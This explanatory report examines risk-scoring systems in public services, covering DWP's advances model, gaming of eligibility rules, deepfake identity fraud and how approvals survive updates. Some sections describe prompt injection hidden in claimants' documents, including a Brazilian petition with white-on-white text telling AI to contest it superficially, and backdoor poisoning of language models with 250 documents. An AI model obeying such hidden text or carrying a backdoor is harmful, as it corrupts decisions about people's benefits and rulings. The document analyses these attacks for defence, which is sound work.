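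The extra scrutiny alone could produce the alleged loop, even though officials decided every application and the labels were therefore not selective. In an invented example, 10 per cent of applicants from each of two nationalities are ineligible, but the tool rates one nationality red and the other green. Officials examine red applications closely and refuse 90 per cent of the ineligible applicants, but also 10 per cent of the eligible ones. With green applications they refuse 30 per cent and 1 per cent. The overall refusal rates are then 18 per cent and 3.9 per cent. If the Home Office fed these rates into the next round of ratings, they would seem to confirm that one nationality was over four times as risky. Dividing refusals by applications, which worked for the two districts, does not help here, because the refusals are unreliable. To correct for this, officials would have to judge at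 least some applications without knowing their colour.

### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP uses a safeguard of this kind with its advances model. It mixes a control group, a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, into the model's referrals. According to DWP, the sample protects against confirmation bias and shows how much fraud the model misses. The department also relies on the sample for its claim of roughly threefold effectiveness (2.9 in 2024–25).

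DWP describes the comparison sample as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the model's advantage could not be 2.9. Suppose staff confirm fraud in a share h of high-risk requests and a share l of low-risk ones. The confirmed fraud rate in the mixed sample would be (h + l)/2, and the model's advantage would be 2h/(h + l), which cannot exceed 2. DWP probably took the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results, so that the sample resembled all requests. Its published method does not specify which.

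If the sample resembles all requests, a model that flags 5 per cent of them and is 2.9 times as effective as chance catches about 15 per cent of the fraud that staff would confirm if they checked every request. DWP puts fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5 per cent of the £0.8 billion it paid. If the same percentage of requests was fraudulent, the rate among flagged requests was 2.9 times that, or no more than about 22 per cent.

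The 2025 fairness assessment gives two ratios for each group, one for how likely the model was to refer the group's requests and one for how likely a referral was to be correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
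| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was also 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data and qualify for the benefit only in unusual circumstances.

DWP counts a result as good if both ratios point the same way, so it was satisfied with the figures for couples and for people who reported an illness. This is a weak test. Referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct as those of single people, which suggests that the model flags couples on much weaker evidence, even if it flags slightly fewer of them. By the same reasoning, the figures for people aged 55 to 65 are worse than those for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were about as accurate as those of UK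 nationals. Even so, whatever the model's overall hit rate, the ratios imply that non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly flagged over a request that staff then approved.

The published evidence does not show whether a feedback loop caused these disparities. DWP built the model's target from the outcomes of past advances, and UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes training data that included past fraud referrals. If staff used to look harder at older or foreign claimants, the model could have learned to do the same. But DWP points out that fraudsters who misstate their circumstances could produce the same pattern. The control group could help separate these explanations, because it contains low-risk requests that staff reviewed without knowing their rating. The assessment does not compare how much fraud staff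 confirmed among low-risk UK nationals and low-risk non-UK nationals. If they confirmed as much among the UK nationals, the higher referral rate would be harder to defend.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". When an MP asked in October 2026 for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, the minister's answer in the UK Parliament included none.

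The retraining that DWP announced in 2025 could weaken or strengthen a feedback loop, depending on which cases it uses. Adding the control cases with proper weights would let the new model learn about people the old one did not flag, while using only the old model's referrals would leave the same gaps. DWP says the control group is for measuring missed fraud and guarding against bias, and does not mention training. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an effectiveness assessment later that year would give details of the retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the Public Accounts Committee on 3 September, is about that assessment.

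DWP faces the same choice with its newer models. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four in development and testing. According to IBTimes UK, the model that DWP was testing in November 2026 picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. The NAO reports that staff had already reviewed 1.15 million such claims by March 2025, and that fewer were incorrect than the department had expected. Those reviews could serve as training data, but the programme targets claims at risk of being wrong, so a model trained on them alone would have little data on other claims.

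### Checking people at random

Before the advances model and other automated controls, DWP made every Universal Credit claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. These appointments were a burden, but they gave the department some evidence about every claimant. Targeted checks reduced both the burden and the evidence, but random checks can restore the evidence with a fraction of the original burden.

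Suppose staff at the hardship office check all 500 flagged claims and a random one in 50 of the other 9,500, which is 190 claims. They find 300 wrong claims among the flagged ones and four in the random sample. Each wrong claim in the random sample represents 50, so the office estimates that 200 unflagged claims were wrong and that the model caught 300 of the 500 wrong claims. Without this weighting, the office would conclude that 304 of 690 claims were wrong, or 44 per cent, when the weighted estimate is 5 per cent. That estimate is still rough, because finding four wrong claims in the sample is consistent with anything from about 55 to 510 among all the unflagged claims.

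The burden falls on the 186 people whose claims were correct. The office had no reason particular to them to ask for their documents, and some needed the money for food that day. Advances give an idea of the delay. When staff review a high-risk request and approve it, DWP pays a median of one day later. That is tolerable for most people, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and the NAO notes that people referred for review are more likely to have to find extra evidence. In Amsterdam, where investigators could ask for bank statements and visit homes, checking people at random would be much harder to justify.

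Random and targeted checks both trouble innocent people. If the hardship office never checks at random, the same shift workers bear the burden every time they move, and they have no way to show that claimants the model passes make just as many mistakes. Random selection gives every unflagged claimant the same 2 per cent chance of being checked, without implying that they did anything wrong. It is fair only if the office keeps the sample small, asks for no more than it needs and does not raise a person's score next time because of a harmless mistake found in a random check.

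DWP already checks random samples of benefit claims to estimate fraud and error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) describes how the department samples five or six benefits each year. In 2025–26 the sampled benefits, including Universal Credit, accounted for 91 per cent of its benefit spending. Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the department had no formal random enquiry programme for advances and inferred the level of fraud from its wider statistics. The control group shows that staff can check random requests for advances. To estimate total fraud in advances from the same group, the department would need to weight the results and have a large enough sample, but it would not have to intrude on claimants in any new way.

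An office could also pay first and check the random cases afterwards. Honest claimants would get their money on time, though some would later have to repay it because of an innocent mistake. The evidence would be weaker, because a fraudster who already has the money has little reason to answer letters. Checks before payment are better at catching people who have studied the model. If a fraud ring files 200 claims designed to score 0.05, the office's one-in-50 sample will include about four of them, and the chance of missing all 200 is less than 2 per cent.

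## Adversarial manipulation: inputs made to mislead the system

A fraud ring that designs its claims to score 0.05 has adapted to the hardship office's model. A shift worker who hears that the office distrusts irregular incomes and takes a job with a monthly salary has also adapted, in a sense. Both now score lower than they otherwise would, but only the ring has done anything wrong. An office that sees its risk scores falling has to distinguish between several kinds of behaviour.

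| Behaviour | Example at the hardship office | Are the stated facts true? | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in circumstances | A shift worker takes a salaried job | Yes | No |
| Lawful presentation | A claimant explains a confusing payslip in her letter | Yes | No |
| False statement | A claimant conceals a recent move | No | No |
| Crafted input | Hidden text in an attachment steers a language model that summarises the file | Possibly | No |
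| Data poisoning | A ring files harmless claims so that the next model learns to trust its profile | Possibly | Yes, at the next retraining |

False statements, crafted inputs and data poisoning count as adversarial manipulation if someone uses them to get an outcome that the true facts would not justify. They often occur together, as in the ring's forged payslips, which are false statements crafted to suit the model. Checking facts will not expose every manipulation, because people can also steer or poison a model with documents that contain no lies.

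### One decision or every decision

Suppose a claimant has an irregular income and has just moved, so her claim would score 0.73. If she forges a payslip showing a steady salary, the claim scores 0.27 and the office pays her at once. The model's parameters and every other claimant's score stay the same.

Poisoning changes a model through retraining. Suppose the ring spends a year filing valid claims from people who have just moved. Staff check them and record them as correct, and the supplier retrains the model on those records. If the weight on a recent move falls from 2 to 1, then z for someone with an irregular income and a recent move becomes −3 + 2 + 1 = 0. The score drops from 0.73 to 0.5, below the office's threshold of 0.7. In the first month, 500 claims fitted this description and 300 of them were wrong. The office would now pay all such claims unchecked, including those from people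 with no connection to the ring, and honest claimants would get their money sooner.

If the supplier counts every claim that nobody reviewed as correct, the ring's undetected frauds also train the next model to classify claims with the ring's profile as legitimate. That would be a feedback loop rather than poisoning if the ring wanted only the money and gave no thought to training.

### A game between an authority and its claimants

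In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who find out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, which they define as gaining an unintended advantage without being dishonest or breaking the rules.

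They model it as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. The other player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change a person's features from x to Δ(x) at a cost c. If h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features, the payoffs are:

Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Contestant gains 2 when a person goes from rejected to accepted, so it changes that person's features only if the change costs less than 2. Jury should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has responded to it.

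The same reasoning applies to a benefit. Suppose a scheme scores people for need and pays everyone who scores 50 or more. The payment is worth 10, and each extra point costs 2 to fake, so anyone less than 5 points short of the threshold gains by faking. If the office raises the threshold to 55, people who truly score 49 or less can no longer gain by faking, but honest claimants who score 50 to 54 lose a payment they were entitled to.

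Suppose there are 100 people at each whole-number score, and half of them would never cheat. With the threshold at 50, the office wrongly pays 200 people who cheat and whose true scores are 46 to 49. With the threshold at 55, it wrongly pays nobody but refuses 300 people who are entitled to the money. Of these, 250 won't cheat, and the other 50 have a true score of exactly 50, so they would only break even by cheating. Another 200 entitled people get paid only because they cheat. Raising the threshold therefore increases the office's mistakes from 200 to 300, and most of the people it wrongly refuses are honest.

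Jury's payoff counts only accurate decisions, so it leaves out what people spend to get a favorable decision. Accuracy is also based on people's original features, so a parent who buys books and reads them with the child counts as gaming the rule. An authority that used this measure uncritically would treat real improvements as errors.

Finding a good rule can also be difficult. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is a price for the new features minus a credit for the old ones, as with buying books. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as a special case of performative prediction where people change the data to beat the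 rule.

### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The score was a fixed weighted average of answers about housing, utilities, education and family members. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas.

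Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 onwards, the number of people dropped sharply at scores just above 47, and the drop grew over the years. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually altered the answers rather than the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They all scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and their forms named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a national survey from 1993.

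Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the drop. The formula does not have unusually many combinations of answers that score just below 47. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003 showed no drop at that score, which counts against the recession of 1999 as the cause. Municipalities did not shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods either. But the drop was larger where mayoral elections were close, and this link appeared only in the six months before a vote. By a rough estimate, about three million people had false scores, at a cost equal to 7 per cent of the health and social security budget.

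The evidence that officials cheated on a large scale is strong, though it rarely identifies an individual culprit. Some families reportedly hid assets or borrowed children for the interview, but such lies could hardly have produced 45,000 matching forms in a day. Camacho and Conover accept that some people with altered scores may have needed help. The case is a warning to any authority that thinks of manipulation as something claimants do, because here the people who knew the formula best and had the easiest access to the data worked for the municipalities.

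### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Colombia released its formula to all municipalities, so nobody could compare them with similar places where it stayed secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment that made such a comparison with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them. The app imitated commercial apps that use phone data to decide who gets a loan, not a government system.

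The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to fake by paying people to change one habit for a week, for example by offering 3 shillings for every text sent. Each additional US cent per text led to about 25 more texts. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier than complicated measures such as the variation in call length. People also differed in skill. Someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

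They then built a standard rule for guessing a person's income, intelligence or phone activity, and a second rule that put less weight on habits that were cheap to fake. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly chose which rule each person faced and whether the person saw the formula. Across the three targets, the typical errors, measured in dollars of payout, were:

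| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23 per cent. The adjusted formula, when disclosed, had an error only 8 per cent higher than the standard formula had when kept secret.

These percentages are uncertain because each rests on only 216 to 252 weekly results. People who saw the income formula did not change their habits by enough to rule out chance. Phone habits also explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income, so the income rule predicted poorly even before anyone tried to fool it. The experiment gives much better evidence that some features are easier to fake than others. The hardship office could apply that finding by relying less on payslips, which are easy to forge. Its decisions would be slightly less accurate if nobody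 cheated, as the adjusted rule was on unmanipulated data (3.75 compared with 3.70). It would also have to avoid relying instead on facts that people cannot fake because they cannot change them, such as their age.

### Borrowed faces in China's tax system

In China, a criminal group fooled a government-run identity check to issue fake tax invoices. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports the account of Shanghai prosecutors, made public at the end of March 2021. The group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on the black market and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded and blinked. It then fed these videos to the identity check in place of a live picture from the phone's camera. Two people charged in the case had been operating since 2018. The fake invoices had a face value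 of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), though the tax lost may have been much less.

The face recognition may have worked as its builders intended, since it compared a face with a record and found a match. The weakness was the assumption that the picture came from a camera pointed at a living person. An accuracy test on genuine applicants would not have revealed this, however many faces it included. The technique has been used since then. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who used AI-generated face videos to get past payment platforms, in a scheme that stole over 50,000 yuan.

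### Instructions hidden in documents

An ordinary letter can manipulate a decision that relies on a language model. Suppose the hardship office adds a model that reads each claimant's letter and attachments and writes a summary for the reviewer. The model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's documents as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting an instruction in the documents for the model to follow, such as to leave an awkward fact out of the summary. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so the next claimant gets a normal summary unless the system carries notes from one case to the next.

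The reviewer may never see the text, because people can hide it in a file's metadata or print it in the colour of the page. Software usually extracts the words from a file before a language model reads them. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, explains that the signs that a passage is suspicious may be in its layout or font, which the model does not receive.

Public bodies already use language models to review documents submitted by people with a stake in the result. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a European system that compares claimed expenses with the supporting documents in about 80,000 applications. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is testing language models that evaluate procurement applications, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026).

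The best-documented attempts to manipulate such systems come from Brazil's courts. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas fined lawyers who had hidden a command in a petition, as IAB's *Indicacao no 61 2026 Inteligencia Artificial no Poder Judiciario* (2026) recounts. The text was white on white, and the court revealed it by changing the font colour. The command told any AI system to contest the petition only superficially, according to OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar. Since defendants contest petitions, the lawyers may have been targeting their opponent's software as much as the court's. In Bahia, the court's AI tool, Galileu, detected a hidden prompt and the court sanctioned the lawyer, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). The bar in Rondônia suspended another lawyer while it investigated similar allegations,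 as Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports.

By July, a technical note from Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ, 2026) was describing prompt injection as no longer a merely hypothetical risk. The note supports a security programme for court AI. The incidents justify that description, but they are all attempts that somebody caught. They don't show how often hidden text has changed a ruling, because a successful attempt would probably look like an ordinary decision.

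A model that consults the web could also encounter hidden instructions by accident, even if no claimant has tried to manipulate it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instances of prompt injection, about 70 per cent of them in parts of the page that readers do not see.

### How far defences help

An office can clean documents before a model reads them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for funding agencies that removes everything a human reader would not see and searches the rest for phrases that resemble commands. It stores digital fingerprints of the original and cleaned files, along with a report of anything suspicious. The hardware then signs a record of which model, scoring guide and text produced the result. An auditor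 could use this record to check that the agency ran the approved model on the right text, but not that the score was fair. No agency has tested the design on real applications. A crude filter could also delete legitimate text, such as descriptions for blind readers who use screen readers, because these are often invisible on the page.

Filters that look for suspicious wording can struggle because the same sentence can be harmless or malicious depending on the context. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that an instruction in a document to send a report somewhere is legitimate if the user asked the software to follow the document, but an injection if the user only wanted a summary. They sorted attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the text is visible and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Nine common test collections together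 missed 13 per cent of the possible pairs of categories. A supplier that reports a low rate of successful attacks may have tested only a narrow range of them.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and tests four of them in a simulation with 1,436 scenarios. The four layers detected 72.9 per cent of attacks but also raised an alarm on 13.8 per cent of harmless messages. If the hardship office had the same rates and 10 of its 10,000 monthly letters contained an injection, it would catch about seven of them and raise about 1,380 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 190 would be correct. Patil's design flags doubtful messages instead of blocking them, which lowers what Patil calls the effective false-alarm rate to 2.9 per cent, but that would still affect about 290 honest letters a month. The comparison is loose because most of the scenarios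 came from public collections of harmful and harmless chatbot requests, which are very different from letters about rent.

Because of these weaknesses, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises organisations never to let a language model be the only judge in a consequential decision. It argues that the material being judged comes from someone who may want to influence the result.

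### Poisoning a language model

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and a small number of malicious documents in that text can change how the model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their training text included documents designed to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Success depended on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the data, so a supplier cannot count on a larger training set to prevent the attack.

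This was a laboratory result, and the backdoor only made the models useless when the trigger appeared. Getting a model to favour certain benefit claims could take more documents or be harder to hide. The incidents in Colombia, China and Brazil all involved changes to records or inputs, not to the rule or model. But if a supplier did sell a poisoned model, every authority that bought it would have the same backdoor, and tests on ordinary cases would probably miss it because those cases would not contain the trigger.

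Some attacks fall between prompt injection and poisoning. Many chatbots search a collection of reference documents before they answer. Patil cites research in which five malicious documents in a collection of a million misled commercial models up to 90 per cent of the time. The attack does not change the model's parameters, but it can affect everybody who asks about the same subject. An office that found such a document would need to delete it and recheck past cases, but not retrain the model.

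### A letter that suits the model

A shift worker asks an AI assistant to write her letter to the hardship office. The assistant keeps every fact true but puts the eviction notice first and borrows phrases from the office's guidance. The office's language model then rates her need higher than it would have if she had written the letter herself. If she is entitled to the money, presenting her case this way is lawful, just as it would be if a welfare adviser had written the letter.

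Suppose instead that she is not entitled to the payment and gets it only because of the letter's wording. If the assistant simply wrote well, the fault lies in a model that rewards style, and the office should correct it without accusing her. If she knew she did not qualify and had the assistant try dozens of versions on a copy of the model until one succeeded, she manipulated the system, even though each sentence was true. The letter could be identical in both cases. Bicakci lists exploiting a model's sensitivity to keywords as a threat to grant evaluation, but an agency that treated every well-optimised application as an attack would punish people for taking good advice.

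The assistant might also invent a dependent child, which would be a false statement made in her name. Whether she deserves blame depends largely on whether she read the letter before sending it. Her neighbour, who wrote his own letter badly, has a complaint in every case, because the model ranks him lower for reasons unrelated to his need.

### Hidden text from someone with a good claim

If a claimant who is plainly entitled to a payment hides a line in her application asking for a favourable summary, she has used prompt injection. This falls outside the definition of adversarial manipulation because the true facts justify the outcome she wants. The definition concerns whether the decision was wrong, and an office may still want to punish the attempt. The court in Parauapebas treated the two matters separately, upholding part of the claim after the defendant failed to respond and fining the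 lawyers for the hidden text.

An office that automatically refused any application with hidden text would sometimes turn away people who need the money over text that an adviser had added. It could also refuse applicants who reused a template without knowing that it contained leftover hidden text. CIJMG (2026), a technical note for Brazilian courts, describes prompt injection as inherently intentional and a form of procedural fraud, which makes proof of intent essential. The wording is often evidence of intent, because a forgotten paragraph about last year's rent is probably an accident, while a command addressed to an AI system almost never is. Even when the wording suggests intent, the office still has to find out who added the text.

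### Thousands of AI-written submissions

AI can also strain a service by making requests easier to submit. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only news outlets or other outside sources did in the other 26. Half of the cases involved both more requests and more complex ones. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

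The researchers do not claim to prove that AI caused these surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. They included only cases that had been publicly blamed on AI, so the collection is better evidence of what officials notice than of how common flooding is. Most of the cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, but a few involved deception, such as the use of AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit in Brazil.

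A surge of honest claims at the hardship office would be data drift, because more people are applying and their letters look different. It would be manipulation if a fraud ring sent thousands of letters to keep reviewers too busy to examine the ring's own claims, even if every letter were true. The office would see the same backlog either way, and its response could hurt the same people. Governments responded to 14 of the 84 cases by making it harder to apply, for example by blocking certain internet addresses. These measures work quickly, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and determined attackers may get around them.

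The office could instead review fewer claims. If applications doubled to 20,000 a month and the mix of claimants stayed the same, staff would receive 1,000 files instead of 500. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would clear the backlog, because claims with two yes answers score only 0.73 and would no longer be reviewed. That change would be an update, and the fraud ring could then report an irregular income and a recent move on every form and still avoid a check.

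## Updates: when a changed system is still the one that was approved

Suppose an auditor approved the hardship office's system in the spring, and the office then raised the threshold, which takes a few minutes. The auditor's figures on how many flags were right and how often honest shift workers had to wait now describe a system the office no longer uses.

Any approval can go out of date like this, because it rests on tests of one version of the system, and an impact assessment likewise predicts only one version's effects on people. DWP's fairness figures for 2024–25 describe the advances model before the retraining that the department then announced, so they are weak evidence about the retrained model. But an authority that repeated every test after every small correction would soon stop making corrections. It needs a rule for which changes leave the old approval standing, which requires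 deciding when a changed system is still the same system.

### What an update can change

| What changes | Example at the hardship office | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Retraining lowers the weight on a recent move from 2 to 1 | The supplier |
| Threshold | The cut-off for review rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | The office |
| Instructions | The language model must now mention missing payslips first | The office or the supplier |
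| Retrieved documents | New guidance replaces last year's in the collection that the language model searches | The office |
| Underlying language model | A newer model takes over the writing of summaries | A firm that may have no contract with the office |

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews how laws, standards and academic papers use the two terms. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. On that definition, new weights or a new language model change the model, while the other updates in the table change only the rest of the system. The distinction matters in law because the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to suppliers of models and suppliers of systems. It also mattered in a Chinese criminal case the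 paper discusses, in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

Retraining that lowers the weight on a recent move from 2 to 1.95 may not change any claimant's outcome, while a new instruction to recommend refusal whenever a payslip is missing could change hundreds.

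### Update opacity

Suppose a shift worker who has just moved house makes a claim in May and is paid the same day. In June she submits identical details but has to wait for a review, because the supplier has since retrained the model. If nobody at the office can explain the different result, this is an example of what the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls update opacity. It occurs when expert users cannot tell, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

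This differs from the usual complaint about black-box models. The hardship office's model has only four parameters, and anyone with a calculator can explain a score of 0.73. To explain why the same claim scored 0.5 a month ago, the office also needs the old parameters, which the supplier may have overwritten. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) extend the idea to other updates that affect a model's outputs or what they mean to users, such as new thresholds and data pipelines. They point out that the information may be missing, inaccessible to the user, or too technical to use.

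One paper's main example is an invented system that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, and the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly and the system stays within its approved limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the change keeps a patient who needed a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system met its requirements, and the hospital that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that the doctor knew about the update.

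Ferrario and Hatherley don't want providers to announce every update, because users would stop reading the announcements. They propose a rule for updates that stay within the approved limits:

disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is a list of measurements from when the system went into use, m(tᵢ) is the same list after the update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a limit chosen in advance. Suppose that after an update, 55 per cent of the hardship office's flags are right, down from 60, and it catches 63 per cent of wrong claims, up from 60. The simplest distance adds the sizes of the two changes, 5 and 3 points, to give 8. If the limit were 6, this would exceed it, and the supplier would have to tell the office.

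Because the rule compares each version with the first one, a supplier cannot hide a large change in a series of small ones. But once a version has crossed the limit, even small later updates trigger a notice until the measurements return towards their starting values. A more serious weakness is that the measurements are totals. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 500 claims and are right about 300 of them, but the new version flags 200 people the old one did not. The distance is zero, so the rule requires no notice, even though those 200 people now wait for money they would previously have got at once. The supplier could detect such changes by running both versions on the same claims and counting disagreements.

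### A test that ignores the parts

Philosophers have long argued about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a test for AI systems that takes no account of the planks:

same system at t₁ and t₂ ⇔ same function, same requirements, and τ(t₁) = τ(t₂)

The function is what the system does, such as predicting which claims are wrong. The requirements are the commitments the system must meet, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. τ is the level at which it meets them, on a scale with a few steps. In a toy example, Ferrario sets τ at 1 when accuracy is at least 90 per cent, at 0.5 between 70 and 90 per cent, and at 0 below that.

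Suppose the hardship office requires at least half of its flags to be right. The payroll change cut the share of correct flags from 60 to 39 per cent, so by this test the approved system no longer existed, although nobody had altered any code. The supplier could have replaced the entire model without creating a new system, as long as the function and requirements stayed the same and at least half of the flags were right. Both results make sense for an auditor, who approved the system for how well it worked and had no interest in the parameters themselves.

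One objection is that a system would stop existing and then exist again whenever its performance fell and recovered. Ferrario replies that a well-designed scale does not register small fluctuations. He also compares a failing system to a watch that has been taken apart, which no longer exists even though its parts do. In his view, anyone who reassembles the parts makes a different watch.

The first reply only reduces the flicker, because every scale has boundaries between its levels. If 52 per cent of the office's flags are right in the long run and it measures 500 flags a month, the measured share will fall below half by chance in about one month in six. The second reply conflicts with the formula. A system that fails in June and recovers in July is at the same level in July as in May, so it is the same system under the formula but a new one under the watch comparison. Ferrario mentions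 a continuous path between the two moments, but his written conditions require equal levels only at the start and end. An office that had repaired its system would not know whether the May approval was still valid.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems include some systems used to decide access to essential public services. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that this assessment sets the baseline for the system's identity. A "substantial modification" then creates a new system, which needs a new assessment.

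The 2024 text of Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The outcome of a dispute over a later update would depend on the amended text.

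The opening words, "a change to an AI system", cover more than the model, so a new threshold or instruction can qualify. A new payroll at the town's largest employer seems not to qualify, because it changes the claimants rather than the software. Changes to staff procedures are harder to classify. Procedures are not software, but human oversight is one of the requirements, so changing who may overrule the model could affect compliance.

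Only unplanned changes can count as substantial modifications, which leaves room for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to such a system and its performance do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Ferrario and Hatherley compare this with the US regulator's approach to medical software, in which manufacturers specify the changes they expect to make and how they will control them. Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, especially in systems that generate text.

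A provider might instead describe its plans so broadly that almost any change counts as foreseen. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for AI agents, which can adjust their behaviour in use. As of early 2026, they found no guidance on such changes from the AI Office, the EU body that helps to enforce the Act.

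The condition about compliance is also unclear. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, but recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. A provider that updates a system and finds through testing that it still complies could carry on under the Article's wording, but under the recital's, the possibility of a problem might be enough to require a new assessment.

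Even careful tests may not settle whether a changed system is still the one that was approved. When the hardship office lowered its threshold from 0.7 to 0.25, it added 2,500 claims to the 500 already under review. If 300 of the original claims and 4 per cent of the new ones contain errors, the share of claims correctly flagged falls from 60 to 13 per cent. But the model ranks claims exactly as well as before. Whether the change affected compliance with the accuracy requirement depends on which of these measures the provider put in its documentation.

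A change of purpose is easier to recognise. It would happen, for example, if the office began using the fraud scores to decide how much each family should receive. Ferrario and Hatherley treat any change of purpose as substantial, but Article 3(23) could also mean that it is substantial only if the provider had not planned it.

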